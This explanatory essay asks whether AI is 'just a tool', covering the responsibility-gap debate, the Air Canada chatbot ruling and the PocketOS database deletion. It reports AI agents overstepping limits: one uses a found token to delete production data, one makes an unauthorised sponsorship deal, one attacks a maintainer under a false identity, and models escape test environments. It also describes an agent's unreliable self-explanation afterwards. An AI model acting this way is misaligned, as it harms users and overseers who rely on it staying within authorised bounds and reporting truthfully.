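# Is AI just a tool? Responsibility for AI systems and the risks they create

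## What the claim that AI is just a tool can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that answer questions, write text and code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on other computers. When one of them causes harm, people often say that AI is "just a tool". They may be making a claim about who is responsible for the harm, which could be the developer that made the AI model, the deployer that used it in a service, the user who gave it a task, or conceivably the system itself. They may also be making a claim about what harms people should have expected from the system.

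When a hammer injures someone, it is easy to say what went wrong and who is responsible, and nobody worries about what the hammer will do by itself. If someone swung it badly or maliciously, that person is responsible. If the head flew off the handle, the manufacturer is.

A guard dog shows how the answers can differ. If the dog bites a postman, the owner is responsible, and in many legal systems must pay damages even after taking every care. The dog, like a hammer, is not held responsible. But it would be foolish to plan for the dog as one would for a hammer, because the dog moves when nobody is holding it. It learns, gets frightened and finds gaps in the fence, so the owner needs precautions suited to an animal.

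An employee is even harder to plan for, because she can understand the rules and work out where nobody checks. Employers in many countries must still pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, though the comparison with a tool is looser here because a court can also fine or jail the employee. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, extends the comparison to AI. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and the definition still works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Human insiders commit fraud, blackmail, sabotage and espionage, which safety instructions for a tool like a hammer don't cover.

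The claim that AI is just a tool can mean two things. The *tool view of responsibility* is the claim that only people and organisations, never the AI system, answer for what the system does. The *tool view of risk* is the claim that an AI system, like any other tool, is dangerous only because its user may misuse it or it may malfunction. A sensible dog owner holds the first view about dogs and rejects the second. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, rejects the tool view of risk for AI in cyberattacks, because the danger now comes from software that starts actions and chains decisions on its own, as well as from malicious people with better and better tools. This argument is about where attacks begin and doesn't settle who is responsible for them.

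The tool view of risk can be tested only if "malfunction" means that the system failed at its job, as a hammer does when its head comes off. If the word covers every result that somebody dislikes, then a dog that bites is also malfunctioning, and nothing could count against the view.

### Status, design and behaviour

Some of the confusion comes from the word "tool", which people use to describe an AI system's standing, its design and its behaviour.

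As a moral and legal status, "tool" means that a thing has no duties and no rights. That status need not follow from the thing's properties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. The court can arrest the ship and, if the owners do not appear, sell it to pay the judgment. Nobody thinks that the ship is conscious. Courts adopted this practice because ships can do immense harm while their owners are in another country or hidden behind shell companies. Unlike a guard dog, a ship is dangerous largely in the way an instrument is, yet the law formally makes it the defendant, although its owners bear the loss.

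Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Google DeepMind, go much further, concluding that communities always confer personhood and never discover it. Philosophers who ground personhood in consciousness or rationality would dispute that. Even if those philosophers are right, a court can decide who can be sued without first deciding what an AI system is.

"Tool" can also name a kind of AI design, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) while he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a research group that expected a vastly superhuman AI to pursue some built-in goal at humanity's expense unless its makers specified the goal with great care. Karnofsky objected that the group had overlooked a safer option, and he gave Google Maps as an example. The program scores several routes and displays the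 best one, which the user can follow or ignore, and it has no goal that tricking the user would serve.

Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then reports the calculation to a person, including A's likely consequences and the alternatives to it, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all software, so they could build the intelligence without the execution. He answered the worry that gathering data is itself an action by saying that the tool takes D as fixed and can propose collecting more data where that would help. Others objected that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this called for security measures against those people, and that anyone in such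 a hurry would be unlikely to wait for a theory of safe goals.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI agents have a competitive advantage over tools that need human approval. If approval takes up a share *h* of the time each decision needs, faster software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never go more than twice as fast as it does now, while a competitor without an overseer can. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will also learn more from less. Since an agent can always decline to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, though Branwen grants that it needs enough data to learn when acting is useless. He also doubts that human approval offers much protection, because people who come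 to trust a system stop checking it.

Events have supported Branwen's economic argument. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* gives survey figures from 2026 in which 29% of industry respondents were piloting agents and another 23% had gone beyond pilots. But these figures are evidence about what firms choose, and Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be *safer* than an agent could still be true even if hardly anybody chose the tool.

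People also call something a tool to describe how it behaves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an advocacy page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, uses the word this way. Its examples are an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests, and another that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The page argues that a screwdriver that planned its way out of the toolbox would no longer be just a tool. Two incidents that campaigners picked cannot establish how common such behaviour is, but they are examples of what would count against calling an AI just a tool.

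*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on the law of civil wrongs, defines "pure tool use" as use in which a person keeps step-by-step control. She supplies a specific input, gets a bounded output and decides what to do with it, as with a calculator or a search engine. Yao classifies stages of an interaction rather than machines, so the same model can be a pure tool at one stage and something else at the next.

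### How an AI agent works

What changes at five past ten is usually that somebody hands over a goal. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal. The word implies neither consciousness nor moral standing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition and adds that the agent works with little or no human oversight. The connecting software goes by the name of scaffolding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026); it gives the model a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer. (Engineers call these attachments the agent's "tools", which does nothing for clarity.)

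Yao uses the example instruction "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week." The model breaks this goal into smaller ones and proposes a first step, such as searching several airlines. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results to the model, which compares prices and proposes the next step. The loop continues through the payment page until the model judges the task complete. The system chooses the steps toward the goal the user set. If she had asked for a draft email instead, the model would have produced one text, and she would have decided whether to send it.

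A *run* is everything one agent does on one task, from first step to last. A single step often looks unremarkable until someone reads what came before it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, says the way agents interact has a "strong trajectory-level character" and concludes that incident reports must change to reflect this.

Yao retells a case from the *New York Times* in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the outreach but not the sponsorship, and he said that he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

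*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains two invented scenarios that test the tool view of risk. In one, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This is misuse, which the tool view covers. In the other, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables the security updates because they require reboots. Nobody misused that agent, and it is hard to say that it malfunctioned, because it did the job exactly as somebody had stated it. The agencies note that AI systems are still software running on hardware, and they want organisations to manage agents within ordinary cyber security.

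Two of those precautions come up often in discussions of agents. A *sandbox* is a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems, so that an agent can run code or delete files there without affecting anything outside. That protection is lost if the isolation fails, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A *guardrail* is a check that allows or blocks what a system does, and a *single-action guardrail* checks each request or step on its own. A rule against promising anyone more than 1,000 francs might have stopped the Davos deal, but this kind of check can miss harm caused by many harmless-looking steps together.

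### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

"Responsible", like "tool", has several meanings. Anything that helps bring about an outcome, even a storm, can be causally responsible for it. Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise, which philosophers usually think requires some control and some idea of what might follow. Liability is a legal duty to compensate a victim or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone whom nobody blames. At Davos, the agent's messages helped cause the deal. It is a moral question whether Heyneman deserves blame for going to bed, and a legal question whether he or the agent's supplier owed the organisers anything. The party that deserves blame may not be the one that is liable.

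Lawyers divide liability further. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, a party is liable however careful it was, as the dog's owner is in many places. Criminal intent is the state of mind, such as purpose or knowledge, that prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes.

The two tool views are connected through negligence. If a careful developer had reason to expect only misuse and malfunction, any other kind of harm looks unforeseeable, and the victim's case weakens. A mistaken view of the risk could therefore let people escape responsibility. Yao notes that the user cannot predict which path the agent will take, and the developer cannot predict which error it will make. Some scholars answer that courts should ask whether the class of failure was foreseeable. It is foreseeable that agents will sometimes depart from what their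 users meant, even if nobody could have foreseen a sponsorship deal in Davos. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose a duty of care, but not as a way to divide the fault between user and developer. Some philosophers go further and argue that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

### Operational risk

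Banks already have a risk category they can use without settling what an AI system is. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international rules on bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, and excludes strategic and reputational risk.

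An agent fits the definition at several points. It is a system that can fail, and it may do a job that a member of staff used to do, within a process designed for a human. If an outsider hides instructions in an email that the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection, that counts as an external event. TechInformed reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system, lists unauthorised actions, wrong decisions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems among the risks of agents. A bank's risk officer could record all of these under existing categories, including unauthorised action, which is usually listed under people.

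However an agent's failure is classified, the bank carries the loss, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) treats sound management of operational risk as a reflection on the board and senior management. The operational risk category thus assumes something close to the tool view of responsibility. It does not assume the tool view of risk, because it includes both people and systems and leaves open which of them an agent will resemble when it fails. The category measures the organisation's own losses, so harm to outsiders registers mainly where the law makes the organisation pay. It also does not specify which precautions a bank should take. When the FSB (2026) sought comment on 12 sound practices for AI, it asked whether they struck the right balance between AI of all kinds and newer forms such as agents.

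Any harm that involves an AI system raises two questions. The first is who is responsible, and whether that means causing the harm, being to blame for it, or having to pay for it. The second is whether someone who thought of the system as a tool, and so watched only for misuse and malfunction, would have expected the harm.

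## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

On the tool view, some person or organisation is always responsible for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this was no longer true of a growing class of machines, those that keep learning after they are switched on.

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Sometimes neither of them has control. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes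 to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss.

His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did and what came of it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules as it goes. Its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, and its operator often cannot supervise it.
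3. Learning by trial and error involves errors, and some of them do harm.
4. So for some of the harm these machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias adds that society won't give up the machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work, so he expects the gap to widen. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but several of his critics distinguish them.

### A lift that learns

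One of his examples is a 90-floor tower whose 16 lifts run on software that uses reinforcement learning. The software tries different ways of sending the lifts around, measures the waiting times, and does more of whatever shortened them. When a week-long conference fills the 34th floor, it learns to leave idle lifts there. Once the conference ends, this becomes a mistake, but the software has to make the mistake before it can learn to correct it. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.

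The building's manager gave no command that stranded the executive, and no person could direct 16 lifts in real time. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that the lifts were following, because the software had learned it from the building's traffic. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but that proof doesn't guarantee how long any one person will wait on a given morning.

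Nobody misused the lift, and nothing in it broke. Matthias calls such errors a feature of any system that learns this way, not merely a product flaw. This is a problem for the tool view of risk, whether or not one accepts his conclusion about responsibility.

The argument's weak spot is a footnote in which Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual doesn't warn of the dangers. He sets the point aside, partly because there may have been no safer system to choose. Many of his critics think the responsibility lies in the decision to sell the lifts.

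### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

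The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it out takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

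Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commanding officer for an autonomous weapon's choice of target if the weapon really makes that choice. The officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility because an artillery officer, who knows that shells sometimes land off target, is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that this comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" only means hard to predict, but the point of these weapons is that they choose their own targets.

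The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be able to. If one could, it would be a moral person, and an army that sent it to die in place of a soldier would have gained nothing.

He compares such robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, takes the use of learning machines for granted and asks morality and law to adapt.

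Sparrow's concession about artillery is a problem for Matthias, who bases the responsibility gap mainly on the fact that nobody can predict or supervise the machine. Sparrow grants that the officer may still be responsible if the weapon is merely unpredictable. His own argument therefore needs the weapon to choose in some richer sense, which he admits is "somewhat mysterious". *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the same journal, objects that Sparrow's position is incoherent because it treats the weapon as making genuine decisions but not as responsible for them.

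### Whether responsibility needs control

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who reply to the argument into people who doubt there is a gap, people who accept one without much concern, and people who think we should worry about it. Those who doubt the gap dispute different premises of the argument.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) describes two replies that reject the premise that responsibility requires control. Santoro and colleagues point out that we already hold people responsible for things they couldn't control, as under strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers have a professional responsibility for dangerous products, even when they can't control what the products do.

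These replies work well for deciding who should pay. But someone can owe damages without deserving blame, as the guard dog's owner may, and Matthias was worried about blaming people unjustly.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility is more flexible than Matthias assumes. It includes attributing an act to someone, asking them to answer for it and holding them to account, and one of these can be appropriate when another isn't. We could demand an explanation from the lift company and make it change the software without deciding that anyone deserved blame. Matthias could accept all of this and still say that nobody deserves blame, but the gap would be smaller, because blame is only one part of responsibility.

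### Whether the machine has escaped

Johnson's own reply is to challenge the premise that learning machines escape human control. A machine that nobody understands or controls can exist only if people decide to create, release and accept it. Letting nobody answer for it would be a separate decision. Neither decision follows from the technology, and designers can choose differently. A 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, for example, put less weight on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. Johnson grants that a responsibility gap could still arise, but only through people's choices.

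The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also stresses that AI systems are artefacts that people design and own. People also decide what standing to give these systems, and she warns against using that decision to shed their own responsibilities.

Locating responsibility in "human choices" is difficult because so many people make them. Johnson's list of the people who shape a technology includes engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public. Her argument shows that the responsibility gap isn't inevitable, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame for a particular harm.

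The philosopher Sven Nyholm looks at the control people have over a machine while it is running. He accepts that an automated car or weapon acts in a limited sense, but sees it as the junior partner in a collaboration. People set its goals, watch how it performs and can change or stop it, so we should ask who was in charge, as we would after a mistake by a human subordinate.

This is persuasive when somebody is in charge. But in Matthias's hardest cases, the machine has more information than its operator or works too fast for the operator to follow. Sparrow expected the same problem in combat, because weapons that wait for human approval would lose to weapons that don't. Branwen's trading firm loses to a rival with no human overseer for a similar reason. Even a pilot who makes the final decision to fire may be relying on "friend or foe" icons that an AI system has produced from radar data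 and that she has no time to check.

### What the decision to deploy restores

A deployer who knows that a machine is unpredictable has chosen to use it, and perhaps that choice is all the control that blame requires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car by the time he crashes, but we blame him for the crash because he could control his drinking. The same reasoning applies to a deployer only if she could have foreseen this kind of harm, had a real alternative, and lacked a good enough reason to take the risk.

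The manager in the lift case could foresee that somebody would occasionally wait a long time, but she had a good enough reason to accept this, because people would wait less on average. Nobody deserves blame for the long wait, just as nobody would for an unlucky wait at an old-fashioned lift, and we don't usually think that having nobody to blame in that case endangers morality.

The weapon is different. An officer who launches it knowing there is a serious chance that it will bomb surrendering soldiers does something badly wrong, and her act is just as bad whether or not it bombs them. She is to blame for recklessly taking that risk, but she didn't decide to kill the soldiers. Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The officer's reasons for launching the weapon wouldn't explain why it bombed men who had surrendered.

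Another of Matthias's examples falls between these two. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it treat doubtful cells as cancerous, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Matthias says we can't justly blame the programmer for a false alarm. That may be right, but the case is quite unlike losing a vehicle in a sandstorm, because somebody decided how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cancers. That person controlled the error rate, though not which patients it would affect, and the patients can fairly ask for a defence of the decision.

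The remaining case is harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Deciding to deploy the system isn't enough for blame here, unless it is always reckless to release something with unknown faults, and then we would have to blame the makers of almost every new medicine. But once a kind of failure is publicly known, the next deployer can't claim surprise. And a developer who sees a dangerous failure in testing and keeps quiet is to blame in a way that a deployer who wasn't told isn't.

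### Gaps that may do no harm

Another critic, Peter Königs, argues that people who believe in a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, haven't made clear when it occurs or why it should concern us.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a more detailed version by Simpson and Müller. When a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, we accept that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if using it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and meets a failure limit as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the point in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI.

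John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. By his definition, quoted in the legal scholarship review Jotwell, a gap arises when a machine causes outcomes that people could once have attributed to a responsible agent. He thinks some of those outcomes put a terrible burden on the agent. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. She can pretend there is a clearly right answer, accept responsibility for a choice that will haunt her, or hand the decision to a colleague, who then has the same problem. If she hands it to a machine, nobody has to carry the burden.

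Danaher treats this as one benefit to weigh against the costs, and he doesn't claim that every gap is good. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the hospital still has to choose a machine and decide which patients it should favour. The tragic choice may only have moved from the ward to a committee. That could be an improvement, since the committee has more time and doesn't have to look at the patients, but its members are still responsible for the choice.

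### Many hands and the nearest human

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to blame any of them. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. She identified three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

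Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the problem of many hands with a partly self-driving car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third may supply the machine learning. The data come from other drivers, and public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the person at the wheel. After a crash, everyone may truthfully say that they couldn't have predicted or prevented it alone, even if together they could have. Bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machines could learn, so a ban on learning machines wouldn't remove it.

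The involvement of so many people can also suggest that many of them are responsible. If five companies were each a little careless, perhaps all five deserve some blame. This is a fair answer to the claim that *nobody* is responsible, though it may not help a victim who has to work out what each company did.

Another danger is that everyone blames the person closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Attention centred on the pilots' mistakes more than on how automation had left them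 facing a sudden emergency with little practice at flying by hand.

The commanding officer in Sparrow's argument could easily become a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Sparrow notes that armed forces already prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for autonomous weapons, and he worries about punishing officers for decisions they didn't control.

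Under the tool view, a human is responsible rather than the machine, but the view doesn't specify which human, so everyone can still blame the wrong one. Suppose a company asks one night-shift worker to approve the actions of 50 AI systems. After an accident, her name will be on the approval. The manager who thought one person could watch 50 systems had far more control over the outcome, but his name may not appear in any record.

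### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps and think much of the debate goes wrong by treating them as a single problem.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with AI |
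| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and their ability and will to act on it | An engineer looks only at the technical benefits of a system |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mostly about culpability, which the replies address best. Tracing harm back to a reckless or negligent decision will often identify someone to blame, and strict liability can compensate the victim even when no one is found. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) likewise argues that there is no culpability gap, but that gaps in accountability and active responsibility remain.

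Accountability is harder. Johnson is right that people can decide who must explain a machine's behaviour and to whom, but a doctor who doesn't know the reasons for it can't give them to a patient, and the people who built the software may not know them either. Sometimes the obstacle is commercial. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who ran welfare systems for US states and were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes. A law could force those contractors to disclose what they know, but it couldn't make them understand the systems.

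The replies help least with active responsibility, because they mostly concern what happens after the harm. Fear of blame gives people some reason to be careful. But an engineer may sincerely believe that her product's effects are somebody else's responsibility, and a soldier who knows the law may lack the training to use a weapon lawfully, or the courage to resist a superior who wants him to use it unlawfully.

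### What AI agents add

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Today's AI agents do most of their learning before release, and the underlying model usually stays fixed while people use it. They are still hard to predict, because they choose their own steps towards a goal. Matthias also noted that software agents act where their creators can't see them, and that the creators may not hear of a fault until much later.

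Agents can now also hand work to other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents to collect information, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user made a lawful and very general request, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang call this an "accountability chasm", but they think courts can trace such harm back to human choices. The problem they describe is therefore largely one of evidence, whereas Matthias thought that nobody was responsible.

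Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*, arguing that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they list 20 conditions that can have this effect. Two of these came only from the interviews. One was that practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or had no contact with them, which is close to a gap in active responsibility. They also cite research showing that some organisations benefit from a lack of accountability and work to preserve it.

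The claim that accountability is "impossible" holds only while the arrangement stays the same. Requiring every agent's owner to register, for example, could make accountability possible again.

The team tested its list on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. The researchers chose this single case because it suited their purpose and judged it with their own questions, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general. The incident behind the case is more informative. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to an open-source software project, then publicly attacked the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent was operating under an invented human identity, and nobody could trace its operator.

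Leibo and colleagues imagine a clearer case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there may be no living person to answer for it. The OpenClaw agent did have an owner, who could be asked to explain why they had set it up, but the maintainer did not know who that was.

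## An airline chatbot and a deleted database

The maintainer in the OpenClaw case didn't know whom to complain to, but Jake Moffatt did, because the chatbot that gave him bad advice was on Air Canada's website.

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers cheaper fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, someone who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, explained on another page of the site that the chatbot's answer had linked to, excluded claims made after the trip.

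In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, had to decide whether the airline owed Moffatt the difference. An Air Canada representative had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". But the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean, in his words and not the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The argument is close to what lawyers call the *autonomy defence*, in which a defendant says it isn't liable because the AI acted on its own. Some statutes now rule out this defence.

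Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and gave out false information without taking reasonable care to check it, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

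The decision leaves unclear whether it matters how careful a company was. It shouldn't matter if a company is responsible for all the information on its website, yet Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless. So an airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars five days later.

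Even so, the result is hard to dispute, and both tool views fit the case. The chatbot was supposed to give customers correct information and didn't, which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. It could only produce text, and Moffatt made the purchase. Anyone who thought of it as a tool would have worried about wrong answers. A single company had deployed it for customers and could correct it.

### Nine seconds in April

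PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for their reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The agent was part of Cursor, a product for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. He gives this sequence:

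1. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system where programmers can try things without affecting the live one. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had didn't match the ones it needed.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is roughly a disk that Railway hosts.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
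4. It sent Railway a single deletion command with that token. Railway's system carried out the command without asking anyone to confirm it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

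Crane wrote this while the data was still missing and he was furious with his suppliers, but Railway confirms the central facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

The weakest evidence is the agent's "confession", which Crane presents as proof. When he asked the agent why it did this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. But a model that is asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of its reasons. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the self-reported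 details. The agent also quoted two of its rules. One was never to guess, which by its own account it had done. The other was narrower than Crane suggests, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention disks.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept separate off-site backups in case of disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both saying that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane says he publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS seems to have spent most of the weekend waiting for an answer.

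Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, so the lasting harm was a lost weekend for PocketOS and its customers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic at that point. Cooper blamed a customer's AI that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but according to both companies' detailed accounts, the agent found the token without anyone giving it access.

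### Who could have prevented the deletion

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in the French site Numerama that people online mostly sided against Crane. The article is titled *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

They had a point. PocketOS chose to use an agent, left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Failures of this kind were also public knowledge. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) described how an agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Crane lists several earlier accidents with Cursor as evidence against it, but any he knew about beforehand count against him too. He doesn't say whether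 he had let the agent run commands without his approval, which would matter a good deal.

PocketOS could less easily have foreseen that a token for managing domains could delete a database. Crane says Railway gave every token full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. So even by Railway's account, the customer's mistake was to pick the wrong option from a confusing menu.

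PocketOS is in much the same position with its customers as Air Canada was with its own. The rental firms paid for a reservation service and had no say in which agent PocketOS used or where it kept their records. If one of them asked PocketOS to cover its losses, blaming the agent would be a poor answer.

Cursor built the scaffolding around the model, so it had considerable control over which commands could run without a person's approval. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. He also says a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in one of its protective modes in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop. If he is right, Cursor had foreseen this kind of harm and knew that its protections could fail. It couldn't have known what Railway would let this token do,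 but the command contained the word "volumeDelete", which made it unusually easy to recognise as destructive.

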